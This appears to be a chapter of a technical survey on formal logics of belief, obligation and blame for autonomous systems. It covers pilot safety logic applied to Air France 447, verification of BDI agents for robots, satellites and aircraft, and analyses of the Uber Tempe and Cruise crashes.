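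### Dynamic Agent Safety Logic

Ahrenbach (2017), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, uses the condition on belief in the opposite direction, to infer from a pilot's action what the pilot must have believed. The inference relies on an assumption in Ahrenbach's Dynamic Agent Safety Logic that pilots believe their actions are safe.

Each action in the logic has an ordinary precondition, which states when the action is possible, and a safety precondition, which states when it is safe. A pilot can pull an aircraft's nose up hard in many situations, but in Ahrenbach's main example this is safe only if the flight computer is in Normal Law, a mode that protects against stalling, and all the airspeed indicators show cruising speed.

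If a is an action, p its safety precondition, and ⟨a⟩true means that the pilot carries out a, the central axiom amounts to

⟨a⟩true → Bp

In Ahrenbach's logic, belief obeys KD45, while knowledge obeys only axioms K and T. Three axioms connect the two: Kφ → Bφ, Bφ → BKφ and Bφ → KBφ. The proof that every belief is knowledge uses the first two, but it also needs axiom 5 for knowledge. Ahrenbach leaves that axiom out, so pilots in this logic can be wrong without noticing.

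Ahrenbach applies the logic to Air France flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, and takes the facts from the official French report. Ice probably blocked a probe that measures airspeed. The airspeed indicators then disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer switched from Normal Law to Alternate Law 2, which lacks some of the protection against stalling. The pilot responded by pulling the nose up hard. The inference from this input goes as follows:

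1. The pilot pulls the nose up: ⟨a⟩true
2. By the central axiom, he believes that the safety precondition holds: Bp
3. The precondition is false, because the mode is wrong and the indicators disagree. By axiom T, he does not know that it holds: ¬Kp
4. By Bφ → BKφ, he believes that he knows it: BKp
5. By axiom D, he does not also believe that he doesn't know it. Since he believes whatever he knows, he does not know this either: ¬K¬Kp

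So the pilot did not know that it was safe to pull up, and did not realise that he didn't know.

Ahrenbach formalized the case in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The instruments give continuous readings, so he divided them into ranges, such as a nose-up angle of 0 to 10 degrees. In the accident configuration, the left and middle indicators show a very low airspeed and the right one shows cruising speed. There is no recording of the right indicator, and Ahrenbach assumes it was still correct. Coq confirmed the conclusion for this configuration, and also a general theorem that any pilot who acts while the safety precondition is false has the same gap in his knowledge.

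The derivation suggests how to prevent such errors. Read backwards, it gives K¬Kp → ¬⟨a⟩true, so a pilot who knows that he doesn't know whether p holds will not act. Ahrenbach defines two properties that a cockpit might guarantee:

- Unsafety Delivery: ¬p → K¬p. If the precondition is false, the pilot knows that it is false.
- Safety Negative Introspection: ¬p → K¬Kp. If the precondition is false, the pilot knows that he does not know it to be true.

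The first implies the second, but the second alone is enough to stop the unsafe action. On Flight 447, a clear message that the airspeed readings were unreliable would have been enough, even if no instrument could show the true speed. Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that makes the inference during flight and dims the less important displays until the pilot corrects the input.

### Whether the axiom assumes the answer

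The central axiom has the same form as the lane-change formula, □(A moves left → B(left lane clear)). The lane-change formula is a specification, which a car can violate, but the axiom holds for every pilot in the logic. The logic therefore cannot represent a pilot who does what he believes to be dangerous.

An inquiry cannot start from this axiom. A pilot who pulls up hard may believe that the stall protection is on, but he may also be startled and have no belief about the mode, or he may think that pulling up is dangerous but every alternative is worse. Ahrenbach regards the mistaken belief about the mode as the only explanation for the inputs on Flight 447. That may be right, but it is a conclusion from evidence about this pilot, and adopting the axiom means assuming it of every pilot. Coq cannot detect this problem, because it checks only whether the theorem follows from the axioms.

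The axiom also attributes more beliefs to the pilot than the explanation needs. The safety precondition has two parts, and believing it means believing both. So the axiom implies that the pilot believed all the airspeed indicators agreed, although two of them showed a very low speed. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe another study of the accident, which used a logic with degrees of belief. It reproduced an official finding that just before the crash the pilots did not believe any of the cockpit displays. If a pilot was still pulling up at that point, Ahrenbach's axiom would imply that he believed the readings were normal.

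(There is a technical problem as well. As Ahrenbach defines truth in the logic, ⟨a⟩true holds whenever the ordinary precondition of a holds, whether or not the pilot does a. Taken literally, the axiom attributes the belief to every pilot who could pull up. The argument needs a separate statement that he did.)

The assumption seems reasonable for a cockpit monitor. Trained pilots seldom do what they think is dangerous, and if the monitor is wrong about a pilot's beliefs, the only effect is a change to the displays. An inquiry could use the same inference as a presumption unless a voice recording or other evidence contradicts it.

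Another of Ahrenbach's cases shows what the logic leaves out even when the presumption is correct. In June 1992, faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator on Copa Airlines flight 201 show a bank to the left. He rolled the aircraft 80 degrees to the right, and it went into a steep dive and crashed. A backup indicator was working. Investigators believe the captain tried to switch its readings to his own display, but an outdated training module led him to use a switch that sent his faulty readings to the co-pilot instead. The logic classifies this case the same way as Flight 447, as an unsafe action by a pilot unaware of his ignorance. But under the four conditions, the captain's belief had support from his own instrument, and he tried to make the check he ought to have made. That the check failed is mainly a reason to question whoever wrote the training module.

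### Obligations that depend on beliefs

A condition about what a system ought to have checked needs a logic that can express "ought", such as deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) combines a simple deontic logic with KD45. In its notation, O(r | e) means that r is obligatory if e holds, and F(r | c) means that r is forbidden if c holds.

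Their example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle coming up behind it (e). The car ought to move right to let it past (r), but there may be a cyclist on the right (c). A prohibition on moving right can depend on the car's beliefs in two ways:

F(r | Bc)

F(r | ¬B¬c)

An autonomous car could follow one of two rules. The first forbids it to move right if it believes a cyclist is there. The second forbids it to move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist there. If the car has no belief either way, only the second rule stops it from moving right, so a designer who wants the car to be careful needs that rule.

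Engesser and Ciabattoni rank the options when rules conflict by giving each rule a weight and adding up the weights of the rules that an action breaks. Suppose the rules O(r | e), with weight 1, and F(r | c), with weight 2, refer to the facts, and the car knows that the emergency vehicle is coming but not whether there is a cyclist. The car then judges each action by its worst case.

| | Cyclist present | No cyclist | Worst case |
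|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Given the car's beliefs, its best choice is to stay. If there is no cyclist, its best choice given the facts is to move right, so the two differ. If there is a cyclist, moving right is both obligatory and forbidden, a conflict this logic permits, and the weights favour staying. This supplies the comparative condition on belief for cars with no good option. A worst-case rule is very cautious, though, because it counts a barely possible cyclist as much as a probable one.

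Engesser and Ciabattoni then rewrite the rules so that they depend only on the car's beliefs:

O(r | Be ∧ ¬(¬B¬c))

F(r | ¬B¬c)

The car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and must not move right if it hasn't ruled one out. If the car has no belief about the cyclist, staying now breaks no rule under either way of judging it. The two verdicts provably always agree if, roughly, every rule depends only on the acting agent's beliefs and none of those beliefs is false.

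The drawback of this agreement is that a car can needlessly delay an emergency vehicle and still get a perfect score, as it does in the rewritten example, where there is no cyclist. A car with no camera on its right side could stay put every time without breaking either rule. It would also meet the conditions of the theorem, because it would have no beliefs about cyclists and therefore no false ones.

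What is missing is a duty to look. The language has no formula for an obligation to hold a particular belief, but looking is an action, so a designer could add

O(look right | Be ∧ ¬Bc ∧ ¬B¬c)

which obliges the car to look if an emergency vehicle is coming and it has no belief about the cyclist. That is a condition on checks written as a formula. However, the framework holds the car's beliefs about the road fixed whatever the car decides, so it can require the look but cannot represent what the car learns from it.

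### Degrees of blameworthiness

Replacing the worst case with probabilities gives a measure that is less cautious. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the action an agent took with each alternative it had. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, let

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

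This is how much more likely a made the outcome. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where c is the expected cost of an action to the agent and N is a number larger than any of these costs. The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. The fraction reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost more. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ may be 1, but few people would blame Bob much for Tom's death.

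Suppose, with invented figures, that moving left with muddy sensors gives a 0.2 chance of a collision, while waiting gives none but adds one unit of delay. The degree of blameworthiness for moving is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if N = 10, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if N = 2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is partly subjective. The same calculation can help decide which checks a car ought to make, since a car has little excuse for skipping a check that takes only half a second.

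The measure assigns blameworthiness separately for each outcome, so an agent who had a better option is not automatically blameworthy for everything that happens. In one example, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them, but reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it requires no sacrifice, 0.8 for the sixth.

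The result also depends on which probabilities go into the formula. As in Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame, these can be the probabilities the agent had or the ones it should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not use a driver's own probabilities if he has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely. If car A's software treats missing readings as an empty lane, A may estimate the chance of a collision at 0.001 when the estimate should be 0.2, and its blameworthiness changes by the same factor of 200. Someone first has to decide what A should have believed, using the conditions on support, defeat and checks.

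Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance while Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not bother with the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but Sibella's fate makes no difference to him, so he intends only Rufus's death. Applying this definition to a machine requires knowing how much it values each outcome, which may not be specified anywhere in its program.

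### Asking what the car would have done

In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) look for a machine's purpose in its behaviour, without using a belief operator or a list of the machine's values. Their tool, soid, needs the program that made the decision and a log of what it perceived. An investigator can then ask what the program would have done in other situations.

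In their test case, a car waits at a junction without the right of way. Another car approaches with its right indicator on. The first car drives into the junction, the other goes straight ahead, and they collide. A reasonable driver might have done the same, but so might a driver who didn't care about the risk, or one looking for a chance to cause a crash. Two questions separate them:

| Car | Might it have waited if the indicator had been different? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not indicating? |
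|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | yes | no |
| Impatient | no | no |
| Pathological | no | yes |

The pathological car waits in the second situation to lure the other car out in front of it.

To answer such a question, soid turns the log entry for the critical moment into equations, such as "signal = RIGHT" and "position = 1.376". The investigator relaxes some of them, for example by allowing any signal. The tool then runs the program with unknown values instead of specific ones and records the conditions that lead to each path. Finally, an SMT solver determines whether the car waits in at least one of the permitted situations (a "might" question) or in all of them (a "would" question).

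Judson and colleagues trained three versions of a simulated car with different rewards. They penalized the standard car heavily for crashing, rewarded the impatient one only for speed, and rewarded the pathological one for crashing. All three drove into the junction in the original situation. When the signal could vary, only the standard car ever waited. When the other car's position could vary as well, the pathological car sometimes waited too, but the impatient one never did. Questions about the signal alone took about 8 seconds each to answer, and those that also covered a range of positions took 2 to 5 minutes.

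Ahrenbach's axiom would attribute to all three cars the belief that driving into the junction was safe, including the car that was trying to crash. The queries distinguish the cars by testing whether the perceived signal affected what each car did. The method still involves belief, because the log records the world as the car perceived it, so changing "signal = RIGHT" changes what the car believed. A similar query would help with the condition on support. If A would still have moved left even if its radar had shown a car there, its belief that the lane was clear was not based on the radar.

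The queries cannot establish whether the other car's indicator was on, or whether the first car had good evidence that it was. They can reveal some faults in how a program forms its beliefs, if that step is part of the program being examined. In another test, a medical program was designed for weight and height in metric units but received them in pounds and inches, so it calculated a body mass index that was far too low and classed a patient as low-risk. Examining only the program's decision rules would not have revealed the fault, because those rules were correct.

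Soid handles only deterministic programs, and Judson and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work. These limits exclude much of the software in current driverless cars. The tool also relies on the investigator to choose the right moment and questions, and on the log and program being the ones from the crash.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), makes it possible to check the four conditions one by one. The NTSB does not assign blame, and the verdicts below are not its own.

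The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while traveling at 44 mph, and tracked her until it hit her. Its software labeled every object and used the label to predict what the object would do. It assumed, for example, that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane and that an object labeled "other" would stay still. It normally also used the object's earlier positions, but it stopped using them each time the label changed. The software first labeled Herzberg a "vehicle" and, as Smart Cities Dive reports, changed her label several times. According to the NTSB, the car never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted where she was going.

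For most of those seconds the car met the condition on belief, since none of its predictions put her on a collision course and so they gave it no reason to slow down. Each prediction also had some support, because it followed from the current label by a rule the designers had approved. But the car failed the condition on defeat. Successive detections showed her crossing the road, which contradicted the prediction that she would stand still or move along the lane. The repeated changes of label were also a reason to doubt the latest one.

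The condition has to cover everything the system has observed, except observations it had a good reason to discard. If it covered only the evidence that a system still uses, a system could satisfy it by discarding evidence. The car's software had set the earlier positions aside, but they still count as evidence because a new label was no reason to think they were wrong.

According to *Blind Spot*, 1.5 seconds before the impact the car planned to steer around what it took for a stationary obstacle, but dropped the plan when its lidar identified a moving bicycle. At 1.2 seconds it recognised an emergency, but its design held back the brakes for one second because Uber was worried about violent braking in response to false alarms. During that second the car carried on although it no longer believed this to be safe, so even the condition on belief failed. The pause was meant to let the software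 verify the hazard or the human operator take over, but the operator received no alert when it began.

After the pause, even the hardest braking the car's design allowed could not have prevented the collision. In such cases, the design called only for an alert and a gradual slowdown. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, slowing gradually has zero blameworthiness for the collision, because it did not make the collision more likely than the hardest permitted braking would have. Its blameworthiness for Herzberg's death may be higher, since harder braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

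The operator was also an agent, and she did not meet the condition on checks because she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

The unusually informative logs in this case recorded how the car classified Herzberg, which paths it predicted for her and what it planned to do, so investigators could read its beliefs almost directly. They also showed no sensor faults. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her correctly and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. Unlike soid's queries, which change the situation while keeping the program fixed, this counterfactual changes only the program. If Uber is right, the sensors had supplied enough evidence for a true belief,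 and the fault lay in how the car formed its beliefs from it.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman before the collision. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and so pulled over, whereas a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. Carrier Management (2024) adds that the taxi also failed to detect where the woman was and was wrong about its own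 position. As Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports, the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little to gain by pulling over.

It is less clear than in the Tempe case whether the taxi met the condition on belief. It believed that something had struck its side, and its rules made pulling over the proper response. But pulling over was safe only if nobody was in the way, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the taxi believed that the way was clear or had no belief about where the woman had gone. If it had no such belief, it failed the condition, at least if "safe" includes not running anyone over. A rule of Engesser and Ciabattoni's cautious kind, which forbids moving unless the car can rule out that someone is underneath, would then have kept it still.

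There was also evidence against the move. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera from the impact until the taxi stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It had also been tracking a pedestrian just before the collision and then lost her, which should have cast doubt on any belief that the way was clear. So the condition on defeat failed, though less plainly than in Tempe, where the car had a series of positions for the pedestrian.

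The taxi most clearly failed to meet the condition on checks. A driver who has just hit something ought to find out what it was and where it is before moving again. The car that hit Herzberg had seconds to act, and continuing while it was still classifying what was ahead was dangerous. The taxi, however, had already stopped. Waiting would have blocked a lane, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, avoiding such a small harm barely reduces the blame for dragging someone.

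Exponent could reconstruct the taxi's movements and classifications second by second, and found no problem with its sensors. People's beliefs were harder to reconstruct. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the published findings, describes 86 pages of partly redacted technical analysis and 109 pages by a law firm, much of which concerns who at the company knew what and when. Cruise commissioned both parts, so they are weaker evidence than an independent inquiry would be.

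A complete log can show that the camera recorded the woman's legs and that the software dropped them, but it has no entry for a check that the taxi never made. Investigators can tell that a check was omitted only by comparing the log with a list of the checks the taxi should have made. If nobody wrote that list before the crash, they have to write it afterwards, when everyone knows where the woman was.

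## Belief specifications that have been verified

Most verified specifications about belief concern BDI agents, programs written in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (adopted plans). Such a program keeps its beliefs in a list, so a model checker can read them at every step of every run. A newer logic, d4L, has been used to include a pilot's beliefs in a mathematical model of the moving aircraft and to prove that the aircraft stays above the ground.

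### How a BDI program chooses an action

Dennis and colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. A Gwendolen program has initial beliefs, initial goals and a set of plans of the form

trigger : guard ← body

A plan's trigger is an event, usually the arrival of a new belief or goal. The guard lists what the agent must or must not believe for the plan to apply. The body is a list of steps that can add or delete beliefs and goals, send messages, or pass an action to other software, such as the motor controls.

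Their simplest program controls a robot that searches a collapsed building, modelled as a grid of squares, for a buried person. The robot's goal is to reach a point where it believes it can leave. Slightly simplified, its plans for that goal are:

| What the robot believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| It is in a square with no person in it, and another square is unchecked. | It marks its square as empty and moves to the unchecked one. |
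| It is in a square with a person in it. | It adds the belief "found", which triggers a message to a second robot that lifts rubble. |
| The whole area is empty. | It adds the belief that it can leave. |

The program's interpreter regularly polls the sensors and updates the robot's beliefs. It then selects a plan whose trigger has occurred and whose guard is true, and works through its body. The goal remains until the robot believes it can leave, so the robot keeps moving to unchecked squares until it detects someone or none remain.

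The model checker, AJPF, uses linear temporal logic with extra operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. Bφ is true if φ follows from the agent's stored beliefs by the program's rules. For example, one rule lets the search robot conclude that the area is empty once it has marked every square as empty. The agent therefore believes only what its program can derive, so it is not logically omniscient and its beliefs do not have to satisfy the KD45 axioms.

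In this language, the belief operator B can only be applied to a simple statement, so a designer cannot write B ¬bad (the system believes that "bad" is false). The designer has to add a positive belief such as "safe", or settle for the weaker ¬B bad (the system does not believe "bad").

### The five-step method

Dennis and colleagues verify such programs in five steps:

1. Write the agent and list every perception and message that can reach it.
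2. Model check the agent in an artificial environment that supplies these inputs at random.
3. Write down assumptions about the surroundings as formulas, and deduce further properties from them.
4. If the agent changes, return to step 1. If more becomes known about the surroundings, revise step 3.
5. If there are several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by proof.

Whenever the agent requests its perceptions, the environment in step 2 chooses them at random rather than simulating the world, and the model checker explores every possible choice. With four yes-or-no perceptions, there are sixteen combinations each time. The result therefore holds whatever the sensors report, including combinations that make no physical sense.

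In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives a small example of an error that this method finds. A robot has one plan for stopping at obstacles and another for following a path. If the designer gives path-following priority, the robot behaves correctly when it perceives only an obstacle or only a path, but drives on when it perceives both. According to Dennis, this mistake is typical, because designers often do not specify properly what should happen when several events coincide.

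### Finding a person in the rubble

For the search robot, Dennis and colleagues checked the property

□(B can leave → (B found ∨ B area empty))

which means that the robot never believes it can leave unless it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also checked, on a grid of three squares by three, that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes of each of the nine squares that it is there.

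Neither property guarantees that the robot finds anyone. That requires three assumptions about the world:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the person's square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

The proof considers two cases. If the robot ever believes it sees the person, then by the first assumption it is in the person's square and has found them. If it never believes this, the model-checked property implies that it eventually believes it is in the person's square. By the second assumption it is there, and by the first assumption it then believes it sees the person, which contradicts the supposition that it never does. So the robot eventually finds the person. An automatic prover confirmed this for the nine-square grid. The proof fails without the assumption that the person stays put, because the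 robot and the person could keep missing each other.

The second assumption is more questionable than it looks. In the program, the robot adds the belief that it is in the new square just before it commands the motors to move there. The belief is based on the robot's own command, not on a reading of its position, so it is false while the robot is on its way and stays false if the robot gets stuck.

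Without further assumptions, one cannot prove that the lifting robot will come to believe a person is free, because it keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear, which may never happen. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved that once the robot believes a person is in a certain square, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free. If one assumes that lifting eventually clears the rubble, it follows that a message from the search robot leads the lifting robot to believe that the person is free.

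### Satellites in formation

Dennis and colleagues then applied the method to satellite software that had not been designed for verification. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, x, y and z, and each thruster has a spare fuel line in case the main one bursts. Ordinary control software calculates routes and fires the thrusters. An abstraction engine turns its data into beliefs such as "thruster x is broken". All perceptions pass through this engine, so the researchers took the list of inputs for step 1 from its code. A separate agent leads a group of four satellites and assigns their positions.

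Some of the results, all from a laptop with a dual-core processor, were:

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No thruster can fail. If planning and carrying out a route always succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. | 33 | 10 s |
| Any thruster can fail. If planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
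| Only thruster x can fail, and it can always be repaired. If planning and carrying out a route succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If all four satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they are in a line. | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| A satellite reports that it is holding its position only if it believes this. | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| If all four respond, then whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line. | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

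The third result covers only thruster x because including failures of y and z made the search too large. Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the agent's reasoning takes no time, so its inputs change only when it acts. The results therefore do not cover a thruster that breaks while the agent is choosing a plan.

Model checking exposed gaps that testing had missed. The team had already run the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that inserted faults, and on physical satellite models in a laboratory. The gaps were cases in which information changed very quickly. For example, a thruster that the agent had just repaired could report a new fault, or a fault could appear after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

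These results are about what the satellites come to believe. To show that a satellite is actually in the middle of the line, one also has to prove that it is there whenever it believes it is. Whether this holds depends on the sensors and control software.

### The lane-change formula on a British motorway

The third study comes very close to verifying the lane-change formula, □(A moves left → B(left lane clear)). Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent that follows the British Highway Code. It keeps to the leftmost lane, moves right to overtake, and then moves back. They verified

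□(change right → B safe right) ∧ □(change left → B safe left)

where "change right" and "change left" are the car's actions. The car never changes lane unless it believes that the lane change is safe. For a single lane, they also verified that it accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They give no state counts or running times for this study or for the search robot.

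These proofs were meant to complement an earlier one, in which Loos and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that cars never collide if they follow certain rules on acceleration and lane changes. Their rule for a safe distance allows for the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind keeps accelerating for a full reaction time before it brakes. However, their cars have no goals such as reaching the speed limit or overtaking. Dennis and colleagues showed that adding these goals does not make the agent break the safety rules.

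The agent receives "safe" as an already computed yes-or-no input, so it would pass the same check even if the formula for the safe distance were wrong or the radar were stuck. The study shows that the car's choices are right given its beliefs, for every combination of inputs. One such combination is the driver braking and accelerating at the same time, which Dennis and colleagues note a broken sensor might report.

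### Rules for unmanned aircraft

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues apply the same tools to a larger set of rules. Their agent, the Executive, is a Gwendolen program that makes the high-level decisions for a simulated aircraft, from taxiing out to parking at the destination. It regularly polls separate systems, including those for fuel, navigation and air traffic control. They give 23 properties. The first seven come from the official Rules of the Air and the next fourteen from interviews with experts about good airmanship. The last two are a second version of one of the official rules and a property used for debugging.

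A selection, slightly simplified:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Avoid other aircraft. | □(B intruder → ◇B emergency avoidance) |
| Do not taxi without clearance. | □(B taxiing → B clearance given) |
| Keep checking the fuel. | □◇B fuel system polled |
| Check the fuel before taxiing. | □(start taxiing → B fuel level is M) |
| Discard old fuel readings. | □(B fuel reading → ◇¬B fuel reading) |

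The symbols □◇ before a statement mean that it must be true infinitely often. The agent regularly deletes its belief that it has polled the fuel system, so it can satisfy the third formula only by polling repeatedly. The formula therefore imposes a formal duty to check, but sets no deadline. The fourth formula requires the agent to believe something about its fuel level before it taxis, but doesn't require it to believe that the level is high enough.

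The formula for avoiding aircraft represents three rules. One of them requires aircraft that meet head-on to turn right, but the formula only requires the agent to switch to its emergency-avoidance phase. It doesn't mention a head-on approach or a right turn. Webster and colleagues assume that, after the switch, the route planner chooses a right turn and the flight controls carry it out. The proof therefore covers only the agent's part in following the rule.

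Checking the fuel property revealed a bug. After 5 minutes and 41 seconds, the model checker reported a run in which the aircraft had landed and parked with an old fuel reading still among its beliefs. The agent asked for its fuel level at three points in the flight but deleted the answer at only two of them. It could therefore hold two beliefs about its fuel at once, one of them false, and might approve a route for which it had too little fuel. After Webster and colleagues added the missing deletion, a second check explored 365 new states in just under two hours and found no error.

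Simulated flights had not revealed the bug, because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. This is a practical argument for specifying beliefs, since the agent's beliefs were faulty on every flight but no flight had gone wrong as a result.

One official rule forbids flying within 500 feet of other people, vehicles or structures, and Webster and colleagues take it to cover other aircraft. They first expressed it as a response to a warning from the collision sensor. To check the distance itself, they built a model with positions, headings and speeds, in which a single aircraft approaches head-on and never changes course. The Executive gains the belief "separation unsafe" exactly when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, and the property is

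□¬B separation unsafe

The model ties the agent's belief to the real distance, so the agent cannot satisfy the property by not looking, as it could in most settings. Webster and colleagues checked the property for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre.

The model was then compared with a detailed flight simulator. At the longest range, the aircraft came within 820 feet of each other in the simulator but only within 1,129 feet in the model, because the model's aircraft turned instantly. With a realistic turn rate, the model's figure fell to 929 feet and the property still held. That was 109 feet more than in the simulator, a difference that would have mattered if the result had been close to 500 feet.

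The more detailed model also covers fewer situations. In the simple environment, the collision warning is either on or off, and the checker tries both each time. Once the model includes positions, the checker tests only the warnings that arise from the encounters in that model. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

### Checking the assumptions while the machine runs

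Trying every combination of inputs is slow, so designers often rule some out. Dennis describes the effect on the single-lane cruise control for the property

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

which means that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always later believe that it is safe or that it is braking. With all sixteen combinations of its four inputs, the check covered 4,906 states and took 32 minutes and 17 seconds. The researchers then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. The check now needed 1,677 states and took 8 minutes and 22 seconds.

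The driver may violate these assumptions, so the researchers wrote them in a notation from which software can generate both the environment for model checking and a monitor for use on the road. To test the monitor, they removed a restriction that let the car overrule a driver who accelerated dangerously. The altered program still passed model checking under the assumptions but was incorrect without them. When a simulated driver accelerated in an unsafe situation, the monitor reported that an assumption had failed. The monitor cannot make the proof apply again, but it can warn an operator or switch the car to a safer mode.

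### Combining beliefs with other proofs

A proof about one agent's beliefs rarely settles what a group of machines will do. Dennis describes a platoon of vehicles that drive close together behind a leader. AJPF was used for the first of the following properties and UPPAAL, a model checker that handles timing, for the second:

- A vehicle that never believes it has received the leader's agreement never starts to join the platoon.
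- If a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle behind the gap has already made room by dropping back from the one in front of it.

Together, the two properties are meant to show that no vehicle starts to join before there is room. They are not enough on their own, because the first is about a vehicle believing that an agreement has arrived, while the second is about an agreement that really has. If a communication fault made a vehicle believe in an agreement that the leader never sent, the vehicle could start to join without a gap and still satisfy both properties.

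Translating one kind of specification into another can also lose detail. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) translates contracts, which state what each component of a robot assumes and guarantees, into formulas about a Gwendolen agent's beliefs and actions. AJPF's language does not handle decimal numbers well, so the formulas use numbered waypoints instead of coordinates, and one general requirement becomes twelve separate formulas.

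Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, use a BDI agent as a safety guard on a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores. Unverified software drives the robot, and the agent stops it if an obstacle comes within five centimetres. The agent has a single plan. When it believes it is too close, it issues a stop command and then adds the belief that it has stopped. With AJPF, the researchers verified

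□(B too close → ◇B stopped)

The formula is weaker than the original requirement in two ways. The requirement was to stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express deadlines, so the formula only uses "eventually". The plan itself also adds the belief "stopped" whether or not the wheels have stopped turning, so a robot with failed brakes would satisfy the formula.

Another doubt is that the formula may have passed the check only because the situation it describes never arises. The environment code printed in the paper supplies only one perception, "stopped", and does so at random. Unless another part of the code supplies "too close", the agent never holds that belief during the check.

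Benjumea and colleagues checked separately that the robot stops. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to model the component that passes commands to the wheels, and proved that it sends a speed of zero whenever the agent has requested a stop. In laboratory tests, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. They add that stopping is not always safe, since the robot might stop next to a hazard.

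BDI agents are still a standard recommendation for this kind of work. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) chooses one partly because AJPF checks the code the agent will run. This happens beforehand, so it does not slow the robot down. The paper also suggests translating verified properties, such as "the agent will eventually believe that it has reached the goal", into ordinary language so people without formal training can judge whether they match what the system needs to do.

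### Motion, belief and learning in one logic

All these proofs need a separate argument to connect the agent's beliefs to the world. Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019), in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, make that connection inside the logic. Their logic, d4L, extends an existing logic for machines that combine software with continuous motion. It describes such a machine with small programs:

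| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := 5 | x becomes 5. |
| x := * | x takes any value at all. |
| ?φ | The run continues only if φ is true. |
| α; β | α runs, then β. |
| α ∪ β | Either α or β runs. |
| α* | α runs any number of times. |
| x′ = v & φ | x changes continuously at rate v for some length of time, during which φ stays true. |

The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α.

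In d4L, a quantity can have two variables. For an aircraft, alt is the real altitude and altₐ is the altitude that pilot a perceives. A possible world gives values only to the perceived quantities, and the real altitude is stored separately. The pilot believes the aircraft is above 1,000 feet if altₐ is above 1,000 feet in all possible worlds. The real altitude can be lower, so the belief can be false.

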